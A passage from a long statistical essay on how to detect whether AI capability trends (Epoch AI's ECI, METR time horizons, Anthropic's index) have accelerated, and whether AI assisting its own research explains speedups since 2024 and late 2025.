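His simulations also show that much of the benefit of feedback comes when it is strong but still below the self-amplifying threshold of R = 1. Without feedback, his simulated AI takes 24 years to reach artificial general intelligence, or broad competence across many kinds of task. Feedback that never reaches R = 1 shortens this to about 21 years. In another scenario, R peaks at only about 1.06 and falls back below 1 before the AI reaches general intelligence, yet the time drops to about 13 years.

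These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24-year figure to fit expert surveys, and no direct estimates yet establish the values of the gain, the hardening or the fraction of AI's work that survives the pipeline. The simulations support a claim about how these quantities interact, but not about how close any company is to the threshold.

To find out, he proposes estimating gain and hardening over successive development cycles, and checking whether improvements in research ability are becoming more effective at producing further improvements. This test is demanding because a company with a half-year cycle would complete only two cycles a year, and conditions would be changing meanwhile.

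### The timing rule

Comparing dates is an easier test because it doesn't require an estimate of R. AI cannot have caused an acceleration that began before researchers found it useful. Coding agents therefore cannot have caused the 2024 speedup in capability scores because, as nostalgebraist notes, they were not yet good enough.

If a trend bends the week a model arrives, that model can't have caused the bend. It couldn't have contributed to its own high score by helping with research, because it didn't exist while researchers were developing it. dprkay applies this reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. If the acceleration includes Mythos, any AI help behind it must have come from an earlier model, such as Claude Opus 4.5.

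The relevant start date for a model is the day researchers inside the company begin using it seriously, not the day it is released to the public. A bend in the trend on release day could come several months after that internal use began.

Current data are too sparse to measure the delay. dprkay fitted Anthropic's scores with a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Moving the change of slope to ten weeks after an early version of Mythos raised the ratio to 1.69. These ratios are so close that they give almost no reason to prefer one delay over the other.

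The rule is also harder to apply when AI becomes useful gradually. METR dates Anthropic's bend to October 2025, so the research behind the first models after the bend must have happened earlier, when AI was doing much less of the company's work than it does now. Lorica reports that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do today, which is consistent with these delays.

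The trend in OpenAI's loss bends in February 2026. Only weeks earlier, its median researcher was making modest use of agents, and pretraining for the first models after the bend probably began before then. This timing counts against agents as the main cause of the initial bend, though not decisively, because a few heavy users could have contributed much more than the median researcher. Faster progress later in 2026 fits the timing of AI feedback better, but would also fit any new training method introduced in the same months.

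## How much data it takes to detect a change in a doubling time

Once faster research starts to affect a trend, an analyst still needs enough new models to tell the new slope from the old one. If leading models arrive every two months, a doubling of the trend's pace takes most of a year to show clearly, and a 30% speedup takes about a year and a half.

### The standard error of a slope

To estimate a doubling time, an analyst takes the base-2 logarithm of each value, so that every doubling adds 1, and plots the results against release dates. The analyst then fits a line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. If the line rises by 3 a year, the quantity doubles three times a year, or once every four months. For ECI, the analyst can skip the logarithm.

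Models don't fall exactly on the line. Some are unusually good for their date, and every score contains some measurement error. A different set of models from the same underlying trend would therefore give a slightly different slope, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference:

standard error of slope = s ÷ √(sum of (release date − average release date)²)

For n models spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the trend line's slope is roughly 3.5 × s ÷ (T × √n), where s is the scatter, or the typical distance of a model from the line. The estimated slope is usually within two standard errors of the true slope.

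Doubling the number of models in the same window cuts the standard error of the trend line's slope by only 29%. Doubling the length of the window cuts it by 50%, even with no extra models, because an error in one score tilts a long line less than a short one. At a steady release rate, the longer window also contains twice as many models, so the standard error falls by 65%. Releasing more versions therefore only partly makes up for a short history.

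The formula also explains why models at either end of a series influence its slope the most. Epoch AI estimates that ECI used to rise by about 6 points a year, based on ten record-setting models without reasoning training. The first is GPT-4, from March 2023, and the other nine came out between February 2024 and February 2025. Without GPT-4, the slope would be 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Epoch AI finds a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models, which is more than double the old pace with GPT-4 included, but only about 30% faster without it.

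### A worked example

Suppose a new model is released every two months, and scores on an index have been rising by 14 points a year, with a scatter of 2 points around the trend. Suppose also that an analyst knows this slope exactly. Progress then speeds up, and the analyst fits a new line to the models released since. After a year there are six of them, and the standard error of their slope is 2.9 points a year. A 30% speedup adds 4.2 points a year, about 1.5 standard errors.

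The table gives the size of the change, in standard errors, for other speedups and waiting times.

| Speedup | 6 months (3 models) | 12 months (6) | 18 months (9) | 24 months (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 14.0 |

By convention, a change is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Here, that means a change of about two standard errors. Because chance can also hide a real change, a true speedup of 1.5 standard errors has only about a 30% chance of passing the test. It would have to be 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance.

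At 14 points a year, a scatter of 2 points is about 1.7 months of progress, so the table also applies to any other trend whose models scatter by 1.7 months. For a time horizon that doubles every four months, that means models typically lie a factor of 1.35 above or below the trend line.

The assumed scatter is realistic, perhaps pessimistic. In Epoch AI's data, the ten older models scatter by about 2 points around their trend line, and the 13 record-setting reasoning models by about 1.2 points around theirs. With a scatter of 1.2 points, every number in the table would be about 1.7 times as large.

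Other assumptions make a change look easier to detect than it is, namely that the analyst knows the old slope and the scatter exactly. If the analyst had estimated the old slope from two years of similar data, a 30% speedup would amount to 3.0 standard errors after two years instead of 4.2. An analyst who estimated the scatter from the six new models alone would need a change of 2.8 standard errors for significance, or 12.7 with only three models. Estimating the scatter from the older data is much better, if the new scores are about as noisy.

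### When a jump looks like a change in slope

In the example, the new line could start at any height. The analyst could instead fit a hinge, in which the new line has to start where the old one ended. A doubling of pace would then be a change of 4.4 standard errors after six months, compared with 1.7 in the table.

This extra power comes from assuming that nothing raised the scores all at once. If something did, the jump appears in the hinge fit as a faster pace. Suppose a new method adds 5.8 points once, while the underlying pace stays at 14 points a year. A hinge fitted six months later would put the pace at slightly more than double. After a year it would give a 57% speedup, and after two years a 30% speedup.

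This problem has come up repeatedly with Anthropic's scores. In its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted separate lines to its earlier and later models' scores on its own version of ECI, which includes internal tests. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which model marked the break. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a blog post, gives the slopes behind these ratios. The pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6.

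The steepest of these slopes is estimated from two models released two months apart. If the scatter were 2 points, the slope's standard error would be about 17 points a year.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. It scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, so its score couldn't show whether the trend at the frontier had changed.

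Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test. Anthropic reasoned that if gains were compounding, this model should be even further above the old line. It scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview had two months earlier. The old pace would have produced a gain of 2.3 points, and the two steeper slopes would have produced gains of 5.0 and 11.6. Since each score is uncertain by about 4 points, the result is strong evidence against the steepest slope but only weak evidence against the middle one.

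By September, Anthropic regarded Mythos Preview as a one-time event that had shifted the whole trend upwards. METR's October estimate of a doubled pace suggests instead that the trend became steeper. dprkay's fit had both a jump and a steeper slope, so both readings may be partly right.

### Telling the shapes apart by their residuals

One way to compare explanations is to fit a single straight line to the whole series and look at the residuals (each model's distance above or below the line) in order of release.

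- After a hinge, the residuals form a V. They fall until the bend and then rise, so the newest models climb further and further above the line.
- After a jump, the residuals form a sawtooth. They fall, leap upwards at the jump and then fall again, so the newest models sink back towards the line and eventually below it.
- If growth speeds up smoothly, the residuals form a U.

The newest models are therefore the most useful for telling a hinge from a jump. In Epoch AI's older series, GPT-4 is 3.2 points above the line, the next five models are below it, and the last four are above it. This pattern could be a V or a U, but GPT-4 is the only model on its left side.

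Separating a hinge from a smooth curve is much harder. Suppose the pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year halfway through a two-year series. The closest quadratic curve, whose slope rises steadily, stays within 1.3 points of the hinge and is typically 0.5 points away. With a scatter of 2 points, an analyst would need more than 100 models to tell them apart reliably. Yet if both continued for another year, they would differ by almost 14 points, about a year of progress at the old pace.

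METR's time horizons show the same difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, fitted four shapes to them, including a straight line on the logarithmic scale and a quadratic, and found that all four fit about equally well. But the straight line projects that sometime between mid-2031 and late 2033 AI will reach tasks that take a person 125 years, while the quadratic projects this for sometime between mid-2028 and early 2032. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, but after fitting it to the data, the estimate of that date remained at the author's starting assumption.

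The straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. So the data give a fairly good estimate of the average pace but don't show whether that pace is increasing. Epoch AI compared eight curves and also found that several were plausible.

### Searching for the date of the break

In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow published what is now the standard test for a break at a known date. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test checks whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would normally produce.

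Knowing the date in advance matters because a test at one date is less likely to mistake random noise for a bend than a search that tries every possible date and keeps the most impressive result. Picking a date by looking at the chart raises the risk in the same way, even if the analyst then runs only one test.

The economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest test statistic from the whole search. According to Mikusheva's lecture notes on time series, nobody knew how large that maximum would normally be without a break until Donald Andrews worked it out in 1993. The table uses the more precise values from Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. The middle columns give the test statistic needed for significance at the 5% level, and the last column converts the value for a change in slope alone into standard errors.

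| Dates searched | Slope only | Level and slope | Slope only, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known date | 3.84 | 5.99 | 2.0 |
| Middle 20% of the series | 6.40 | 9.13 | 2.5 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 | 10.78 | 2.8 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 | 2.9 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 | 3.1 |

An analyst who searched the middle 70% of a series for a break, but used the threshold meant for a break at a known date, would find one in about a third of series that had none. With the correct threshold, a doubling of pace in the worked example is still easy to detect after a year, but a 50% speedup no longer is.

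Even these thresholds are only a rough guide for AI trends. They come from a theory of long series, and the longer of Epoch AI's two series has 13 models. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) notes that Andrews also assumed explanatory variables whose behaviour doesn't change over time, but the explanatory variable in a trend is the date, which always increases. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that the thresholds perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or when some observations are noisier than others, and both problems occur here.

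They recommend simulation instead. The analyst starts from a line without a break and creates thousands of artificial series by randomly reversing the signs of the real residuals, so models with large residuals keep large ones. The analyst then searches each artificial series for a break in the same way as the real one. If the real series gives a larger maximum than 95% of the artificial ones, the break is significant.

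### Breaks near the end of a series

The usual search for a break leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, because a line through one or two points can take almost any slope. In a series of 13 models, that excludes about two at each end. The search therefore can't find a break among the newest models, where an acceleration caused by AI would be most likely.

The newest models also strongly affect the fitted trend but are poorly measured. If the last score is 3 points too high, the error adds 2.6 points a year to a slope fitted to six models and 9 points a year to one fitted to three. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, and a time horizon that doubled every four months would take 14 months to grow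 that much.

Index scores become uncertain at the frontier for a similar reason. Most of Anthropic's tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its ability precisely. Anthropic also recalculates every score when it updates its set of tests. Its score for Mythos 5 fell from 161.3 in June to 159.5 in September, a drop equivalent to well over a month of progress.

In April, Anthropic checked for false breaks by repeating its analysis for each earlier release date with only the results available at the time. If every new model had looked like a break when it came out, the apparent break at Mythos Preview would mean little. This check is useful for any short series, but it can't show whether an unusual model starts a new trend.

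### How the choice of models affects the trend

Many charts include only models that set a new record. Luck helps a model set a record, so the models on the chart have been luckier than average. After one model gets a very lucky score, the next few may be missing from the chart even if they are slightly more capable. Including only records also prevents the series from falling, which can make its scatter look too small.

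Neighbouring models often aren't independent either. For example, o3-pro is a version of OpenAI's o3 that reasons for longer, and the two scores are less than half a point apart. A method that raises one model above the trend line will usually raise closely related models too. If the correlation between neighbouring residuals were 0.5, the standard error would be up to 1.7 times as large. A 30% speedup after two years could then amount to about 2.4 standard errors instead of 4.2.

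More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. If a company releases a model every six months, its best public model is three months old on average. If it switches to every two months, the average age falls to one month, and at 14 points a year the best available score ends up 2.3 points higher even though research is no faster. Releasing more models also raises the best score by chance. With a scatter of 2 points, the best of 20 equally good models will score about 1.4 points higher on average than the best of five. Both effects raise the level of the trend, which makes the slope look steeper while releases are becoming more frequent.

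To check for this problem, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with several versions of the data. One version included only the main numbered releases. For another, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive records and used a value for every day, so that months with many releases did not get extra weight. Its main conclusions held in every version. Interpolated daily values add no information, so an analyst who treated 635 days of them from 13 models as independent would get a standard error about seven times too small. Epoch AI instead compared how well different curves predicted later data, and tested the ranking of the curves by removing blocks of days.

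Testing many trends also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests ten independent series that haven't changed, each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have accelerated. Requiring 0.5% significance for each test brings that chance back to about 5%, but a change must then be 2.8 standard errors to count. AI measures are usually correlated, which lowers the chance of any false alarm but makes several more likely to occur together.

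### What to decide before looking at the data

Some groups have already fixed parts of a test in advance. Epoch AI chose to judge its curves mainly by their forecasts over six months. It has also published a range that should contain the score of the next record-setting reasoning model 90% of the time if the trend continues. For a model released at the end of 2026, the range is about 166 to 176. A higher score would be surprising, but one such score wouldn't be enough to tell a one-time jump from a steeper trend. Anthropic's policy threshold specifies the size of the effect to test for, which is a sustained doubling of pace.

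A complete plan would specify:

- the version of the index, and how to handle recalculated scores
- which models count, and whether to date them by release or by the end of training
- the period that defines the old trend
- the suspected break date, based on evidence other than the trend, such as when researchers began using a model heavily, with an allowance for delays
- a new line that can start at a different level as well as rise at a different rate
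- the significance threshold, adjusted for any search over dates and for the number of series tested
- the date of the final analysis, so that nobody stops early at a flattering result

In the worked example, five new models would show a doubling of pace at 3.7 standard errors after ten months, which suggests waiting at least that long. "Sustained" would also need a definition in months, because a growth spurt could last ten months and then end.

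The plan should also say what a negative result would mean. If there were no significant change after a year with six new models, that would nearly rule out a doubling of pace, but a 30% speedup would still be quite possible.

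## The acceleration in capability scores since 2024

Capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. The most likely cause is reasoning training, because AI systems were still too weak to contribute much to research. The rise may have sped up again since late 2025, and AI speeding up its own development is a much more plausible cause of that than of the 2024 acceleration.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

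The most thorough public analysis of the 2024 speedup is Epoch AI's April 2026 study. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Two allowed a change of pace, one with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models and the other with a single bend at whatever date fitted best. The other five steepened smoothly: a line with a slight logarithmic bend, a quadratic, a power curve, an exponential, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a definite date. The time-horizon measure is already a logarithm, so all five mean that its doubling time is shrinking.

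A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict new ones badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of models from the following six months and recorded the typical error. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this until the end of the data. If leaving out a model or a short stretch of data could reverse the ranking of two curves, Epoch AI treated them as close competitors.

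On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onward fit the data worse than curves that allowed progress to speed up. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best across the three. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several smooth curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than of the exact shape of the acceleration. The two-line fit also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew how well reasoning models had done when it divided the models into these groups.

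WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the speedup is real but narrower than the other measures imply. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

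### Why reasoning training is the best explanation for 2024

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek come close to a controlled experiment on reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, released 25 days later, adds reasoning training to the same base model. In the table Epoch AI published in September 2026, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. At the old pace of about 6 points a year, that 6.6-point gain would have taken roughly a year.

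An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated a 90% speedup in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This seems to contradict the explanation, but a fit that allows a bend and no jump would tend to give too early a date, because the line has to start rising early to reach the level after the jump in time. In the September data, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the other line. If it is extended backwards, the two meet in early February 2024, when no reasoning model existed. The same analysis found a 40% speedup in METR's time horizon in October 2024, which fits the release of reasoning models much better.

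A jump alone would not explain why reasoning models also improved faster afterwards. A plausible reason is that companies had used little compute for reinforcement learning before 2024, so they could multiply it many times without adding much to the total cost of training. If so, the extra speed should fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, because its compute can then grow no faster than the total. Epoch AI also notes that, in the same few months, models began to use more compute while answering, so "reasoning training" here stands for a group of related changes.

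AI feedback is a poor explanation for this break, because useful coding agents came only after the scores had already sped up.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure has a more natural unit than the ECI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people took, and reads the model's time horizon off the curve.

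In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. An exponential trend fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Later estimates, which gave more weight to recent models, put the doubling time at about four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update puts it at 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

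The fall in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 means the pace nearly doubled, much like the change in the ECI. The fall from four months to 3.6 is a speedup of only 11%, and METR changed its tasks between those two estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the set of tasks and recalculated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models measured before. The update by Kinniment and colleagues then added much longer tasks, because the previous set was unreliable above 16 hours. The newest models' scores therefore depend partly on tasks that weren't used to measure the older ones, so an 11% change isn't good evidence of a further speedup.

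The overall trend is more reliable than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, including tasks that some or all of them failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies them all by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true time horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows.

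### Whether the ECI has sped up again

Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024 comes from one straight line through 13 record-setting reasoning models. Splitting the series at October 2025, when METR thinks Anthropic's progress sped up, gives 14.0 points a year for the first six models and 18.3 for the last seven. The difference is 2.1 standard errors, below the roughly 2.3 needed for statistical significance with so few models. The difference also depends on where the second line begins, since starting it two months earlier, with GPT-5, lowers its slope to 16.7.

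The last model in that record-setting series is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The two models' scores may not be comparable, because Epoch AI had recalculated its scores in the meantime. It estimates them all together, so adding a benchmark or model can change the scores of existing models. Without accounting for the recalculation, the gain is 11.5 points in five months, or 27 points a year, nearly twice the trend.

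Comparing published scores shows how much they changed. ProPakistani reported the scores of two models in June, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the scores from when GPT-6 Astra joined the index.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 162.5 |
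| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 |

Four scores rose, and the oldest model's score fell. Changes like these make the trend steeper even though no model has improved.

A fairer estimate combines the gaps between models that Epoch AI scored at the same time. Fable 5 was 1.4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol in September, GPT-6 Astra was 4 points above Sol when it joined the index, and Fable 5.2 was 5 points above Astra in November. That puts Fable 5.2 about 7.6 points above Fable 5, a pace of 18 points a year. If Astra's score rose for reasons specific to Astra, such as new test results, the pace could be as high as 25 points a year.

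Even without rounding, the slope between two models five months apart has a standard error of about 4 points a year because of ordinary scatter. A pace of 18 points a year is therefore compatible with the old trend, but 25 would be hard to reconcile with it. Epoch AI's September forecast gave a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for a record in that week of November, so even the unadjusted score was only at the upper edge of the range.

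Changes in scoring method can also affect the slope. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*, the index now uses each model's best result across all its settings instead of scoring each setting separately. Recent models often come with several levels of reasoning effort, which gives them more chances at a high score than a 2023 model with a single setting.

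### Anthropic's index and the Mythos jump

The largest claimed speedup since 2024 comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate is that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

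METR said its estimate might be too high because Anthropic may have tuned its models to the kinds of tests in the index, and because the company's earlier progress was comparatively slow, which makes any later pace look faster. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

Epoch AI's index provides a rough outside check. The record score among Anthropic's public models rose by 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 18.5 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. That is also a speedup by a factor of 1.4, although the later rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points a year. Including Fable 5.2 raises the factor to 1.6 with its adjusted score, or 1.9 with its unadjusted score. The public data suggest an acceleration, as the AECI does, but are too noisy to confirm a doubling.

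Much of the argument is about whether Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was a single jump or the start of a steeper trend. On the AECI, Todd counted it as about six months of progress in two months. Outside analysts who converted the score to Epoch AI's scale got roughly 161, close to the trend value of 159.6 for that week. The two results don't really conflict, because the conversion uses Anthropic's own data. Mythos was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but only slightly ahead of the industry trend, as one would expect if Anthropic was catching up.

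Todd had also heard that Anthropic set its scale incorrectly, by giving 130 points to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original version from June. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, this mistake would stretch the scale by about 27%, so the same pace of progress would look faster in AECI points than in ECI points. It would not affect METR's ratio of 1.9, because it would stretch the old and new slopes equally.

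A bigger training run could explain a jump without any change in the pace of research. At the exchange rate between compute and ECI points given earlier, Mythos's 5.8-point lead over Anthropic's old trend line corresponds to about 2.4 times as much training compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Mythos took around 10^27 calculations to train, which roughly matches the industry's long-run trend but may still be high for Anthropic. Leaked information places Mythos in a new tier of models larger than Opus, and Todd points out that it cost about five times as much to use, which also suggests a much larger model. Anthropic could make such an increase once, but it couldn't keep multiplying the size of its models every few months.

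If Mythos were only a one-time jump, later models' scores should have risen at the old rate from a higher starting point. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models could fit this pattern but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

That is weaker evidence than Mowshowitz suggests, because a change of 0.2 is small compared with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Fitting a single line through the later models also makes any jump in scores look partly like a steeper slope. dprkay's fit, which allowed for both a jump and a change in slope, still found that the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the old one. The best reading of Anthropic's scores is therefore that they jumped with Mythos and that the trend also became steeper, but by less than a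 factor of two.

### Whether the speedup depends on the scale

A sceptic could object that this evidence depends on arbitrary units. Nobody has shown that going from 150 to 155 on the ECI is the same amount of progress as going from 130 to 135. If a point represents less progress at higher scores, steady progress would look like acceleration.

To see how far this objection goes, it helps to know where the points come from. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts from the problem that any one benchmark can compare models only while they are neither failing nearly everything nor solving nearly everything. Models pass through that range quickly, so a long trend has to join many benchmarks together. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI did this with a standard model from educational testing:

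chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates every model's ability and every question's difficulty together. Epoch AI then shifts and stretches the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The choice of 130 and 150 is arbitrary but harmless, because shifting or stretching the whole scale keeps a straight line straight. The shape of the formula matters more, because a different formula could rank the models in the same order but space them differently. If each point above 137 counted for only 45% as much as a point below it, the slope of 14 points a year would shrink to about 6, and most of the difference in pace between the two groups of models would disappear.

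Some of the evidence would hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. DeepSeek-R1 would still rank above DeepSeek-V3, with 18 models between them in Epoch AI's ranking. The dates on which companies reach the same score wouldn't change either. This table uses Epoch AI's September scores, rounded to whole points.

| ECI score | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
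| 143 | o1, December 2024 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 156 days |
| 147 | o3, April 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 166 days |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 109 days |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 56 days |
| 162 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 47 days |

OpenAI took 372 days to go from an ECI score of 147 to 162, and Anthropic took 253. Any one of these delays could be off by a couple of months, because a one-point error in a score can change which model counts as the first to reach a level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was only about a point short of 143 in February 2025. The shrinking delay is still good evidence that Anthropic sped up relative to OpenAI after about September 2025, regardless of how much capability an ECI point represents. It can't show whether both companies sped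 up compared with their own past.

METR's time horizon avoids part of the problem because it is measured in human working time. But the choice of unit still matters, because a constant doubling time means steady progress only if going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from one week to two.

The measures may also share a bias, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. If developers trained harder on work that resembles the tests, the ECI, the mathematics index and the time horizon would all speed up. The AECI would too, and Todd guesses that it contains even more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index.

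The mix of subjects tested noticeably affects the scores. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering, which puts it ahead of Astra in that subject, although it trails Astra on the full index.

Models perform less impressively on work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard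 expected of an employee.

These results concern the level of ability, which can be low and still improve quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is more relevant because it also compares rates of improvement. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. The speedup is probably real for well-specified technical tasks, but nobody has shown a similar one for work that depends on judgement.

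### AI feedback as a cause of the later speedup

Timing counts against AI feedback as a cause of the acceleration in 2024, but it doesn't count against it in the same way for the later trend. Coding agents became useful during 2025, and researchers used them heavily in 2026. It is still unclear whether the agents helped enough to explain the later trend.

AI probably wasn't causing the acceleration in spring 2026. Anthropic's researchers had said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, and later gave an average of four times for Mythos. Todd doubted these figures because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He preferred an estimate of 1.6 times, which he thought would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute. Even the researchers' figure for Opus 4.6 was too low to explain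 how far Mythos was above the old trend.

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from a doubling of pace to the help it would require. Progress comes from both better algorithms and growth in training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2 to 3 times allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the speedup. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the contribution of researchers' work must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to around ten times, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

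By October 2026, some Anthropic staff estimated their speedup at up to 12 times in informal polls, which would be enough. EconoTimes reports that METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them carefully. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution, and AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work on their own. METR adds that much of the evidence it could not publish had more than one plausible interpretation.

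If AI's help was too weak to cause the speedup in early 2026 but strong enough by October, something else must have started it. One possible cause is further gains from reasoning training. Davidson thinks part of the recent acceleration came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, rather than from more research effort. Such gains could also hide the effect of AI speeding up its own development. If they faded during 2026 while AI's help grew, the trend could stay nearly straight even as its cause changed.

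Anthropic's faster progress could also come from catching up with OpenAI, since a company that is behind can copy what is already known to work. That advantage disappears once the company takes the lead, as Anthropic did on the ECI with Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5.2 then beat the previous record by 5 points. If Anthropic keeps up its faster pace through 2027 while at or near the front, catching up would no longer be a good explanation. Faster growth in research effort still could be, because METR's conclusion that compute did not cause the speedup covers only training compute, not compute for experiments.

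## Algorithmic efficiency as what remains after inputs are counted

To check whether faster growth in research effort explains a speedup, an analyst first has to work out how much of the improvement in capability came from better algorithms rather than more training compute. The analyst can then test whether those algorithms improved faster than growth in staff and experiments can explain, as we would expect if AI is speeding up research.

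### Subtracting training compute

Algorithmic efficiency is a residual, like productivity in economics. On a logarithmic scale, its growth is the growth of effective compute minus the growth of training compute.

Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so analysts infer it from capability scores. They need to know k, the number of points a model gains when the natural logarithm of its training compute rises by one and nothing else changes:

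growth of algorithmic efficiency = (points gained per year ÷ k) − growth of training compute

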